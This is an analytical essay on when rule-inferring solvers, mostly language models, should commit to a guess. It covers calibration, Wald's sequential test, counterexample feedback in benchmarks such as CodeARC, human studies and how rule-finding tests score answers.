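The calibration figures count each turn separately, so a rule held for several turns counts several times. A model that is 80% sure of a wrong rule for one turn and then 80% sure of the right rule for four turns looks perfectly calibrated. It was right on four turns out of five, but only one of its two rules was right. GPT 5.2 Pro held correct rules for a long time, which may explain part of its good calibration.

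The two-thirds threshold assumes that one more turn will show whether the guess is right. If it takes *k* turns, an immediate correct guess saves *k* points, and the threshold falls to 2/(*k* + 2), which is one half for two turns and one third for four. The rule "only aces" may take many turns to confirm, since the solver can play an ace only when it holds one. If GPT 5.2 Pro needed its 4.6 turns to find out whether its guess was right, it should have guessed when it was about 30% sure.

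The derivation also assumes that the solver learns nothing from a wrong guess that it wouldn't learn from the next card. If the reply "incorrect" saves the solver one later turn, a wrong guess loses one point instead of two, and the original threshold falls to one half.

Both corrections favour earlier guesses, but allowing only one guess would favour later ones. Suppose a solver that finds out its current rule is wrong can still expect to score 15 points. Guessing now still gains one point if the rule is right but loses all 15 if it is wrong, so the solver should wait until it is about 94% sure.

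### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a general method for deciding when to stop collecting observations. His test chooses between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The test continues until this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. To keep the chance of error at about 5% in each direction, the limits are roughly 19 and 1/19.

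A solver can apply the same idea to the odds that its rule is right. Suppose it starts out 20% sure, which is odds of one to four, and a wrong rule would predict each new answer correctly half the time. Each correct prediction then doubles the odds, while a single wrong one disproves the rule. After three correct predictions, the odds are two to one, which is the two-thirds threshold, and after four the solver is 80% sure.

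A correct prediction doesn't change the odds between two rules if both predict the same output. GPT-4.1's run of sorted strings, for example, gave it no reason to choose its false rule over the true one. A solver that only counts successful predictions will commit too early whenever its queries are poor.

The number of candidate rules also affects when a solver should commit. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) shows that the evidence needed to commit to one rule grows with the logarithm of the number of rules not yet excluded. For example, suppose all the rules are equally likely at first and each wrong rule has an even chance of surviving each answer. A solver that considers ten rules becomes two-thirds sure after about five answers. One that considers 1,000 needs about eleven, so its timing is no worse even though it commits later.

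Chan and Cotterell's algorithm for finding hidden Python functions stops once one group of equivalent programs has a probability above one half. Its starting probabilities come from a language model. For all six models tested, the group with the highest starting probability was right much less often than that probability implied, so the algorithm often stopped early with a wrong program.

Language models that decided when to stop did worse than Chan and Cotterell's algorithm in most cases. With ten starting examples and a limit of 30, Qwen2.5-7B on its own stopped after an average of 27.9 examples and found the right program 16% of the time. The algorithm, using the same model, stopped after an average of 20.9 and found the right program 32% of the time. Better stopping isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because the algorithm also selects the queries and weighs the candidate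 programs.

### What a wasted turn costs

Besides continuing to confirm a settled rule, a solver can use a turn without learning anything by repeating an earlier query, making a malformed call that the task rejects but still counts, or submitting a new input whose answer it already knows, such as `sun` in the opening game.

By the counting bound, five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 rules, and each wasted turn halves this number.

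| Wasted turns | Most rules that 5 turns can distinguish | Most rules that 20 turns can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 16 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 8 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 2 | 65,536 |

How much this matters depends on the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, a solver needs four good queries, so it can waste one turn of a five-turn budget or sixteen turns of a 20-turn budget. With 1,000 candidates, it needs ten good queries, so it can waste ten turns of a 20-turn budget, but five turns would not be enough.

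Unlike the other kinds of waste, extra confirmation may expose a rule that the solver hadn't thought of. If a solver has 20 turns, faces no penalty for using them, and finds its rule on turn 8, it might as well use several more to test unusual inputs. With five turns, it can rarely spare more than one. GPT 5.2 Pro's average delay would use up 92% of a five-turn budget but only 23% of a 20-turn one.

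*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found evidence of both too little checking and too much. It studied the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. AI readers examined 50 plays in which the model had got stuck on a level, and judged that it had tested its rule before relying on it in 11, partly tested it in 25 and not tested it in 14. These counts are uncertain, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found a test in 21, while the first had found one in only 8.

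The researchers then trained the model on examples of careful checking. When it wrote down a rule as code, it compared the rule with its record of the game 82% of the time, up from 18%. But on 30 new games with the same time limit, it completed 55 levels instead of 141. Its typical reply also became more than three times as long. Every training example contained a check, so the model couldn't learn from them when to skip one. The training also changed other behaviour, so the extra checks may not have caused the whole decline, but they weren't enough to improve play.

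### Agents that don't stop searching

Most studies of when language models stop use agents that search for information rather than solvers that look for a rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven such agents on questions that require combining two facts. Each agent could take up to eight actions, and in some runs the search tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs.

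When asked separately about each result from a failing tool, the agents called it useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on one question out of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on one out of 284. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of the 284 right.

The agents may have seen no reason to stop because the basic prompt didn't include the limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to 16 roughly doubled their calls to the failing tool without making them more successful. When shown a running count of useless results, these models still didn't use it to decide when to stop.

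Zhang and colleagues then had a program, rather than the agents, decide when to stop. In the spirit of Wald's test, the program made each agent answer after five results in a row that the agent had judged useless. This raised success by 3 to 10 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four open models across a mix of working, recovering and failing tools, so the agents' judgments were good enough to act on.

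Turning on a reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop sooner, whether or not the evidence justified it. With a failing tool, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### Agents that answer without enough evidence

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* that search agents answered too early more often than too late. They introduced SeekBench, which labels whether the evidence at each step of a search is clear and sufficient. The agents were small, based on models such as Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained model answered without ever having found good evidence in 63.1% of its runs, and failed to answer despite having it in 3.0%. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the figures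 were 35.3% and 8.5%.

(An appendix states that the trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs. This doesn't match the study's own tables, where the highest figure for any of them is 46.1%.)

Repeating a search barely helped these agents get better evidence, but refining it or following up on a result did help. So an agent that merely waits longer before answering may gain nothing. Even when the trained agents had good evidence, they answered correctly only 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% when they had none. Better timing would still have left many of their answers wrong.

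In *CaRT* (2025), Liu, Qu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to recognise when it has enough information. The model read a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient and decided after each answer whether to stop and make a diagnosis. Before training, it rarely stopped, whatever the patient had said. After ordinary training on examples of when to stop or continue, it stopped more often as the conversation grew longer, still regardless of the patient's answers.

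The researchers got better results by training the model on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. They taught it to stop after the version in which this exchange made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and to continue after the other. The trained model stopped mainly when it had just received important information. According to the study, good stopping still depends on asking good questions, because there is no right time to stop if no question brings out the decisive symptom.

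Newer models also answer on incomplete evidence. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing software documentation, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agents had missed decisive evidence and filled the gaps with plausible assumptions. But writing documentation is even less like finding a hidden rule than a search is.

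Searching resembles rule finding because the solver has a limited number of turns and must decide when it knows enough. But a search can turn up a document that states the answer, while no finite set of outputs proves a rule if every program is a candidate. Search results can also be affected by tool failures and by facts the model already remembers, neither of which is a factor when the rule is newly invented and every query returns the correct output. The percentages from these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often solvers mistime their guesses in rule finding. The gap between judging and acting may well occur there too, though. A solver could notice that its last five queries ruled nothing out and still submit a sixth like them.

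### The reply that timing cannot supply a missing rule

Better timing can't help a solver that never thinks of the right rule, because it will announce a wrong one whenever it stops. In the number games, where no model could commit too early, the best model still failed 27% of the time with the standard prompt.

The penalty-free Eleusis scores give a rough idea of how much each part matters. A correct guess on the first turn earns the maximum of 30 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.0, which is 13 below the maximum. It lost 3.5 of those points through wrong guesses and delay, and the other 9.5 before it had the right rule or in rounds where it never found it. Timing therefore accounts for about a quarter of its shortfall, and for at least two fifths of GPT 5.2 Pro's.

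Some of each part is unavoidable. Even a perfect player would need some turns to find the rule, so not all of the 9.5 points reflect poor queries or poor reasoning. The penalty-free score also gives credit as soon as a model's rule is right, even if the model has no good reason to believe it yet. Suppose a solver thinks of the right rule on turn 6, rules out the last plausible rival on turn 9, and guesses on turn 12. The penalty-free score counts all six turns of delay as lost to timing, although the solver had good reason to wait for the first three.

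Most of the difference between strong and weak models seems to come from how quickly and how often they find the rule, since Hugging Face reports that removing the penalties didn't greatly change the ranking. Louapre suggests that a model's style of guessing determines its success almost as much as its ability to find the rule. That may be true of GPT 5.2 Pro, but it solved 97% of its rounds, so its caution explains lost points much better than it explains failures to find the rule.

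*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) compared the benefits of better timing and better record-keeping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 turns to answer questions that required combining four facts. In one version, it kept a list of confirmed facts, hypotheses and open questions. From a set turn onward, a message told it to answer if it had at least two confirmed facts.

| When the message came | Right answers | Ran out of turns | Right when it answered |
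|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Turn 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

Keeping a list raised the model's success from 42.0% to 49.1%. Telling it to answer from turn 14 on added another four percentage points, but the same message had no effect on an agent that didn't keep a list. A prompt to commit seems to help only when the solver has organised what it knows well enough to answer.

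*Witness* (2026) gave models the true rules of eight puzzle games. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.8, which was 34.1 points higher than with a prompt of the same length that gave only general advice, so its main difficulty was finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B improved by only one point, to 10.1, so it also had trouble using the rules it was given. The experiment doesn't separate errors of timing from errors of inference, however, because a model that is given the rules doesn't have to infer them or decide when to trust its own.

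A better measure would record three turns in every round: when the right rule first appears among the solver's hypotheses, when the answers rule out its last rival on the researchers' list, and when the solver commits. If the right rule never appears, timing isn't the cause of the failure. A solver that commits before the last rival is ruled out saves turns but takes a risk that may not be worth it. A solver clearly commits too late only if it continues after the last rival is ruled out and the task penalizes extra turns. Hugging Face already records most of the data needed, since its models write down a rule on every turn.

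## What a checked guess is worth

In the card game, a wrong guess is mainly a penalty. But in a task where guesses are checked, the solver also learns from the result, so a guess can serve as an experiment. If guesses and queries use the same turns, the solver has to decide which would teach it more, and that depends on the feedback it gets on a wrong guess.

### Three kinds of feedback

When a guess is wrong, some tasks report only that it is wrong. Others also give an input on which it fails, and the most informative include the correct output for that input.

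After the three answers in the opening string game, four rules still fit. The hidden rule swaps the first and last letters, but the solver guesses that it reverses the whole string.

| Feedback on the guess "reverse the string" | Rules that survive |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Swap the ends, reverse the first three letters, reverse only odd-length strings |
| Wrong on `stone` | Swap the ends, reverse the first three letters |
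| Wrong on `stone`, which gives `etons` | Swap the ends |
| Wrong on `abaa`, which gives `abaa` | Swap the ends, reverse the first three letters, reverse only odd-length strings |

Knowing that the guess fails on `stone` also rules out reversing only odd-length strings, because that rule predicts the same wrong output, `enots`. In the last row, reversal turns `abaa` into `aaba`, but the other three rules all happen to leave it unchanged, so seeing the true output rules out no more rules than learning that the guess is wrong.

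A plain query of `stone` would also have returned `etons`, but the guess might have been right, and it didn't require the solver to think of `stone`.

In a yes-or-no task, the failed input is as informative as the full counterexample, which also includes the correct output, because the correct output must be the opposite of what the guess predicted. When there are more than two possible outputs, the full counterexample can be much more informative. Suppose the hidden rule adds the same letter to the end of every string, and all 26 letters are equally likely. A wrong guess fails on every input, so learning that it failed on `stone` rules out only the guessed letter, while seeing the correct output, `stoneq`, identifies the rule.

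The next table gives the average number of turns needed to make a correct guess, if guesses and queries each take one turn. In the string game, the four rules have the same probabilities as before (1/2 for reversal, then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8), and the query or counterexample is `lamp`.

| Method | String game | Added letter |
|---|---|---|
| Query first, then guess | 2 | 2 |
| Keep guessing, told only "right" or "wrong" | 1.9 | 13.5 |
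| Guess first, with a counterexample and its true output | 1.5 | 1.96 |

Guessing when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong" works well if there are few candidates and one is much more likely than the rest. With 26 equally likely candidates, it is a very slow way to find a letter that any query would reveal. A penalty for wrong guesses, such as the two points in Eleusis, makes guessing first less attractive in both games.

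In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) worked out how much seeing the true output can matter in general. A learner that sees it needs a number of guesses proportional to a measure of how complex the set of candidate rules is. Hiding the true output can multiply that number by about *k* log *k*, where *k* is the number of possible outputs, which can be enormous for a string rule.

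These results assume that the choice of counterexample would stay the same if the guess and the hidden rule were swapped. Random choice meets this condition, and so does always returning the simplest input on which the two differ. Angluin's equivalence queries allow any counterexample, including the least helpful one. Suppose the hidden rule accepts exactly one of 1,000 passwords, and each guess must name one password. With the least helpful counterexamples, a solver may need 999 guesses in the worst case. A wrong guess and the hidden rule differ on only two inputs, the guessed password and the true one. If the task returns one of these at random, each wrong guess has an even chance of revealing the answer, so the solver needs about two wrong guesses on average.

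*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) has a similar result for any finite list of rules. When the counterexamples are random and the guesses are chosen by a randomised method, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining rules on average. About ten counterexamples are then enough for a list of 1,000 rules.

### Differential testing and CodeARC

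*CodeARC*, the set of hidden Python functions from Wei and colleagues, finds counterexamples by differential testing, which runs the guessed program and the hidden function on the same inputs and looks for an input on which they behave differently. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs in advance, because the hidden function supplies them.

The search uses Pynguin, which generates tests for Python code automatically, and Mokav, which has a language model write them. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, these tests can target the program that the solver proposed. A pass still means only that the tools found no difference, because no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

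The benchmark has 1,114 functions from three older collections of programming problems. They are between 2 and 74 lines long, averaging 9.5. The solver starts with ten input-output pairs and may observe up to 30 in total, so it can make 20 queries of its own. It also gets two checks, but it can only use a counterexample from the first because the second marks the final answer.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 18 models tested, solving 52.7% of the functions when their names were hidden and 59.5% when they were shown. With names hidden, o1-mini solved 47.7%, DeepSeek-R1 41.3% and GPT-4o 28.7%. These scores are now dated, and in March 2026 Wei and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only the same 18 models.

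With names hidden, o3-mini observed an average of 16 pairs, so it used only about six of its 20 queries. This may be partly because the prompt instructed models to get the function right first but also to keep queries and attempts to a minimum.

In one published run, a check helped the model correct its guess. The hidden function returned true if all the items in a list were different. After ten queries, with inputs that included negative numbers, empty strings and true-or-false values, the model wrote a program that compared every item with every other. The check returned the counterexample `[1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]`, for which the hidden function gave an error and the model's program didn't. The model inferred that the hidden function put the items into a Python set, which can't contain lists. It rewrote its program to use a set too, and passed.

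A query with a list inside a list would have revealed the error too, and the model had ten queries left. But it had no reason to try one, because its idea of the function didn't include errors. (Many programmers would consider the first program just as good. Differential testing counts any difference in behaviour, whether or not a user would care about it.)

### One more query or one more check

Wei and colleagues varied both budgets. The table shows how the limit on queries affected two models, with the results for hidden and visible names combined.

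| Pairs the solver may observe | Queries of its own | o3-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 53.8% | 49.6% |
| 30 | 20 | 56.1% | 50.5% |

Without any queries, o3-mini solved more than half of the functions. Allowing 20 queries raised its success rate by 4.8 percentage points and o1-mini's by 6.8, and most of o1-mini's gain came from the first ten.

More checks also raised success rates for all four models in a separate test. Wei and colleagues didn't directly compare an extra check with extra queries, but their results for o3-mini allow a rough estimate. Of its first programs, 38.9% passed the check. With two checks, it solved 51.3% of the functions without queries and 56.1% with up to 20. The second check therefore seems to have added between 12 and 17 percentage points, depending on whether the model wrote its first programs before or after querying.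 Either figure is well above the gain from 20 more queries.

This doesn't mean that counterexamples are generally worth more than queries. A second check also gives a model another try, which might sometimes succeed even if the model received only "wrong" as feedback. Wei and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing a version that withheld the counterexample. The comparison also depends on how good the models' queries were, and o3-mini left most of its queries unused.

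A check involves far more work than a query, because the testing tools can run many inputs through both programs before they return a single failure. If a task counts all of this as one turn, a check is a good use of a turn. Someone who has to test by hand might prefer a few well-chosen queries.

A guess needs a check only if it fits the examples already seen. o3-mini wrote 2,228 first programs, counting each function twice, once with its name and once without. Of these, 1,506 fitted all ten starting examples, but 640 of those (42%) failed the check. A counterexample was useful for these 640 because they fitted all the data the model had. The other 722 programs conflicted with at least one starting example. Checking such a program is wasteful because the model already has an input on which it fails.

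### What the 2026 results add

The newest results on *CodeARC*, from November 2026, come from Chan and Cotterell, who tested their algorithm with six small open models. The algorithm makes no checks before its final answer, while the models working alone had two. Starting from one example, the algorithm still solved more functions with five of the six models. With Qwen2.5-32B, it solved 33%, compared with 25% for the model alone. Ministral-8B did better alone, solving 24%, compared with 17% with the algorithm. No results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026.

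So good use of queries can outweigh an extra check, at least for weak models. But the algorithm also sampled about 110 candidate programs per problem, while the models alone submitted no more than three on average. To see what the queries contributed, Chan and Cotterell tested a method without them. It sampled 112 programs per problem, discarded those that conflicted with the starting example, and returned one from the largest group that behaved alike. With Qwen2.5-32B, this method solved 22% of the functions, while the full algorithm solved 34% in the same test. With Llama 3.2 3B, queries made almost no difference (16% and 17%).

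The gain for Qwen2.5-32B is large for so few queries. Runs that returned a program included only 2.3 to 2.7 pairs on average, counting the starting example. A query probably provides much more information when the solver has one pair than when it already has ten, which may be why queries helped less in the 2025 test.

The algorithm often stopped early with a wrong program, and a counterexample could have exposed the error. For each of the six models, between 52% and 72% of the programs it settled on were wrong. A method that queries until its candidates agree and then has the result checked might do better than either method alone, but Chan and Cotterell didn't test this combination.

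In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different problem. The hidden rule was a regular expression, a pattern that accepts some strings and rejects others. For example, `(a b)*` accepts any number of repetitions of `ab`. The difficulty depends largely on how deeply such repetitions are nested.

In one version, the model received random strings, each labeled yes or no, starting with three and going up to 3,000. In the other, it started with at most eight strings and could make up to twelve guesses. It received up to 250 counterexamples for each wrong guess, and it also reviewed its mistakes and repaired its answers. The table shows the share of hidden expressions found with random strings, then with counterexamples.

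| Model | One level of repetition | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29%, 62% | 14%, 38% | 14%, 38% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52%, 100% | 14%, 86% | 19%, 76% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 38%, 90% | 14%, 48% | 14%, 57% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 90%, 100% | 71%, 95% | 75%, 86% |

Counterexamples helped every model, but GPT-5.4 needed them much less at its highest reasoning setting. Each figure comes from one run on each of about 21 expressions, so a ten-point difference is only about two expressions.

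Liu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120B with counterexamples but without the reviewing and repairing. The model found 86%, 71% and 62% of the expressions at the three levels, so most of its gain came from the counterexamples themselves. The teacher program grouped similar failures into one pattern, such as `S[0-9]#run` for ten strings that differ only in a digit. When it gave separate strings instead, the full system's success at two levels fell from 86% to 48%.

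The repair step is useful even when a solver has no checks left. Models often returned expressions that conflicted with examples in their own prompt, and the repair step identified these conflicts and prompted the model to try again. Without it, gpt-oss-120B's success fell by 10 to 19 points. Some of this drop may come from losing extra feedback, because the repair step also tested each new expression against the hidden one.

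None of these versions let the model choose its own strings, so the study shows that counterexamples beat random examples but doesn't test whether they beat good queries. Because each guess could return up to 250 counterexamples, the study also can't show how much a single one helps.

### People with unlimited queries

In *Mystery Functions*, an honours thesis at Brown University, Huang (2020) studied how people divide their effort between querying and guessing. Students used a web page to find what a hidden function did to a number, a pair of numbers or a list. They could make as many queries as they liked. When they had an idea, they wrote it down and predicted the outputs for three new inputs in a quiz. After a wrong answer, they could return to querying or give up.

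The students came from a psychology participant pool at Indiana University and a software engineering class at Brown. The thesis gives conflicting totals: 68 and 80 students in the abstract, 62 and 80 who submitted at least one usable guess, and 168 participants in part of the analysis. The 62 and 80 fit the results below best, because the percentages are shares of usable final guesses.

| Hidden function | Completely correct, Indiana | Completely correct, Brown |
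|---|---|---|
| Average of a list | 73% | 87% |
| Median of a list | 15% | 70% |
| Whether the sum of a list is odd, as true or false | 16% | 82% |
| Whether the sum of a list is odd, as 1 or 0 | 13% | 83% |
| Sum of all whole numbers from the first input to the second | 0% | 57% |
| *x*(*x* − 1)/2 | 17% | 45% |

The real gap is wider, because only 47% to 67% of the Indiana students' answers were usable, compared with at least 91% at Brown. A single Brown student graded all the guesses.

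Most students guessed late. The quiz was taken only once by 67% of students at Indiana and 86% at Brown. Collecting data first made sense because queries carried no penalty, but students who took the quiz more than once still made 38% of their queries at Indiana, and 39% at Brown, after their first attempt.

Students with the best and the worst final guesses took the fewest quizzes. Huang concludes that good guesses didn't come mainly from repeated feedback. That seems right, but the quiz counts don't show that the feedback was useless. Students who found the rule on their first try didn't need it, and some of the weakest may have given up. A fair test would have varied how many quizzes students could take.

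To see how students chose their lists, Huang counted how many numbers they inserted, deleted or replaced between one query and the next. Consecutive changes of the same kind formed a chain. The most common change was replacing one number (31% of chains), followed by inserting one (18%) and replacing two (10%). Chains averaged only about two queries, but longer ones, averaging about 4.5, often appeared between single changes.

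Huang takes this as evidence of systematic testing. It may be, although the thesis doesn't compare the chains with what chance would produce. Small edits also keep queries close to earlier ones, and the quiz could include inputs unlike any the student had tried. For the sum between two numbers, the quiz included the inputs 5 and 2, for which the function returns 0. A student who had always entered the smaller number first would have had no reason to expect that.

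### Why Huang changed the quiz

The quiz had the same three questions every time. At Indiana, a student who got one wrong could then query that input, read the correct output and pass on the next attempt without understanding the function. For the Brown students, Huang blocked queries for any input they had already seen in the quiz.

This changed the feedback. At Indiana, one extra query on a failed input revealed its true output, which completed the counterexample. At Brown, the students knew which input had failed but couldn't look up its true output, much like the models that Yin and colleagues tested on their hidden functions. The change made the quiz a better test of understanding, but it also removed one of the most informative queries, an input on which the student's rule had just failed.

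Looking up answers was a problem only because the quiz repeated the same questions. *CodeARC* can safely reveal the true output because its next check searches for new failures. The Indiana students could have kept their counterexamples if the quiz had asked new questions each time.

Blocking the queries also didn't protect the true-or-false function. A wrong answer reveals the right one, so a student could pass within four attempts by changing one answer at a time. This function's printed answer for the list −8, 3 is "false", even though the sum is odd and the version that returns 1 or 0 gives 1. Unless this is a misprint, the quiz marked students wrong for using the rule that the thesis describes. A solver that relied on such a check would abandon a correct rule.

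### When to guess early

Guessing early is a good experiment when the task returns a counterexample with its true output, the penalty for a wrong guess is small, and the solver has another guess left. It is especially useful once the solver can't find an input on which its remaining hypotheses disagree. More queries would probably just confirm those hypotheses, while checking a guess can reveal an input the solver hadn't considered, such as a list inside a list.

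The solver should keep some queries for after the checked guess. A counterexample shows that the guessed rule is wrong on one input but not always why, and querying one or two variations of that input may reveal the reason. With 20 queries and one useful check, it is therefore better to guess after ten or twelve queries than to wait until none are left.

When the solver learns only whether a guess is right or wrong, guessing early makes sense if one rule is much more likely than the others. Otherwise, a query that separates several rules usually gives more information. In the string game, guessing reversal with this feedback gains one bit, while querying `lamp` gains 1.75 bits.

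A solver is guessing to avoid an experiment if it could already name a rival rule and an input for which the two rules give different outputs. For example, a solver that suspects the rule only swaps the end letters should query `lamp` before announcing reversal. Guessing is also avoidance if the solver hasn't compared its guess with the answers it already has, or if it responds to "wrong" by announcing the same rule in other words, as three of Wason's students did.

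## What a success score shows

A solver can pass a check without knowing the rule, as the Indiana students did when they looked up the quiz answers, or know the rule and still fail. How often each happens depends partly on how the task marks answers. Most tasks ask for predictions on new inputs, have a language model judge a stated rule, run a proposed program alongside the hidden one, or simulate play under the proposed and hidden rules.

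### Predictions on new inputs

Predictions are easy to mark, but they test a rule only on the kinds of input in the test set. One string rule, for example, reverses its input, deletes spaces, moves lower-case letters forward by one and leaves capitals unchanged. A solver that has submitted only lower-case words might conclude that the rule reverses the string and moves every letter forward by one. It would also leave spaces in, because it has not tested any input that contains them.

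| Test input | Correct output | Solver's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| `lamp` | `qnbm` | `qnbm` |
| `zebra` | `bscfa` | `bscfa` |
| `planet` | `ufobmq` | `ufobmq` |
| `Red fox` | `ypgefR` | `ypg efS` |
| `AZ` | `ZA` | `AB` |

If every test input is a lower-case word, the solver gets them all right, even if there are a thousand. If the test has ten such words plus `Red fox` and `AZ`, the solver gets ten of the twelve right. Yin and colleagues would score this as 83% because they count the share of correct predictions, while Wu and colleagues would count it as a failure because they require every prediction to be right.

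Test inputs can also reveal the rule. One of the hidden rules in Wu and colleagues' test returns 1 if a string contains `ab` and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.1 had samples that included `jav`, which gives 0, and `pabee`, which gives 1. Its leading idea was about repeated letters until it saw the test inputs, many of which contained `ab`, and suddenly switched to the right rule. Wu and colleagues found many other cases like this, and they suggest asking for code or an explanation instead.

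Random test strings would not have revealed the rule, but only about one random five-letter string in 170 contains `ab`. A solver that always answered 0 would therefore pass a test of ten such strings 94% of the time.

A prediction can also be wrong because the solver miscalculated. Yin and colleagues think this explains much of the models' trouble with physics. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by letting models run Python.

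### A stated rule with a model as judge

If the solver states its rule in words, no test inputs can leak, but a judge has to decide whether the stated rule means the same thing as the hidden one. In the category games of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the judge is a second copy of the playing model. A judge's rate of agreement with a human checker can be misleading. If 90 of 100 guesses are wrong, a judge that always answers "incorrect" agrees with the checker 90% of the time.

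Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On guesses, it was 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat but only 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral-Small-24B's success rate is therefore less certain, because a bad judge can end a game on a wrong guess or reject a right one.

In *Numberwang*, a pilot study with eleven models and ten rules about lists of numbers, Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged the final answers and had instructions to be fairly lenient. The models found only 11% of the rules on average, so strict marking is unlikely to explain the low scores.

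### Programs run side by side

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapts Wason's number game for language models. Each hidden rule accepts or rejects a triple of numbers. The solver can test up to 30 triples and then makes one guess at the rule, written as a Python function. A program compares the guess with the hidden rule on 64,000 triples of small whole numbers, 10,000 random triples between −200 and 200, and some hand-made cases.

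Solvers may submit numbers up to 999, though, so the comparison covers only part of the permitted range. If the hidden rule were "increasing, with no number above 500", the guess "increasing" would pass unless one of the hand-made cases included a larger number.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) extends this method to whole programs. A model gets a program's documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video software FFmpeg. An AI agent with access to the source code explored each original program and recorded its behaviour as tests, which the model never sees. A typical program has about 770 tests.

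For the PHP interpreter, these tests run about 62% of the lines of code, slightly less than the developers' own tests do. A rebuilt interpreter could therefore pass them all and still get some features wrong. This did not matter in practice in May 2026, because none of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the share of tests passed as the share of features that work, since a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

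### Simulated play

Louapre tests a guess in the Eleusis card game by comparing it with the hidden rule over 100 random continuations. A guess that differs from the hidden rule in 1% of continuations has about a 37% chance of being judged the same.

Some differences between a guess and the hidden rule can't show up in a given round. Suppose the hidden rule is "the same colour as the last accepted card" and the row begins with a red card. Only red cards can follow, so the guess "only red cards" would pass. That mark is fair because the solver could not have discovered the difference in that round, but the same guess would give wrong answers in a round that began with a black card.

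### The main tests side by side

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 small games in which a model queries a hidden state and then submits an answer. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a fixed list of string transformations and allows no queries.

| Test | Answer | Budget | Free to stop early | Cost of a wrong guess | Marking |
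|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, six kinds of function | Predicted outputs | 10 or 20 turns | No | Loses that test question, after one or two attempts | Comparison with the true outputs |
| Wu and colleagues, numbers and strings | Predicted outputs | 20 or 30 rounds | Only by predicting everything correctly | None | Every prediction must match |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, word categories | Rule in words | 20 turns, including guesses | Only with a correct guess | One turn | A copy of the playing model |
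| *Numberwang*, lists of numbers | Rule in words | 19 rounds of five lists | Yes | Failure | A lenient model |
| Geng and colleagues, programs, languages and equations | Rule in words or numbers | 5 to 50 rounds | Yes | One round for a failed test | A model's grade, or closeness to the true numbers |
| Louapre, card game | Rule in words | 30 turns | Yes | Two points | Simulated play |
| Wei and colleagues, Python functions | Program | 20 queries and two checks | Yes | One check | Search for an input that separates the programs |
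| Banatt and colleagues, three numbers | Program | 30 tests | Yes | Failure | Comparison on about 74,000 inputs |
| Yang and colleagues, whole programs | Program | 1,000 steps and six hours | Yes | Failure | Hidden tests |
| Fan and colleagues, 474 games | Depends on the game | A turn limit | Yes | Failure | A program checks the answer |
| Hua and colleagues, string transformations | List of rules | No queries | Does not apply | Failure | Comparison with the true rules and the examples |

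All the published scores below for these tests come from models older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do much better.

### Detecting bad timing

Only the card game can measure both early and late commitment. The tests by Yin and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues can measure neither, because the model never decides when to commit. In the category games, committing too early or too late barely affects the score.

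Banatt and colleagues' test allows only one guess, so it can reveal that a model committed early. Claude 3 Haiku guessed after 6.8 queries on average, although it could have made 30, and found one rule out of 50. But a model's score doesn't fall if it spends ten extra queries confirming a rule it already knows. *Numberwang* and the tests by Geng, Wei, Fan and their colleagues can also show that a model stopped while other rules still fitted, but their success scores don't penalise late commitment either.

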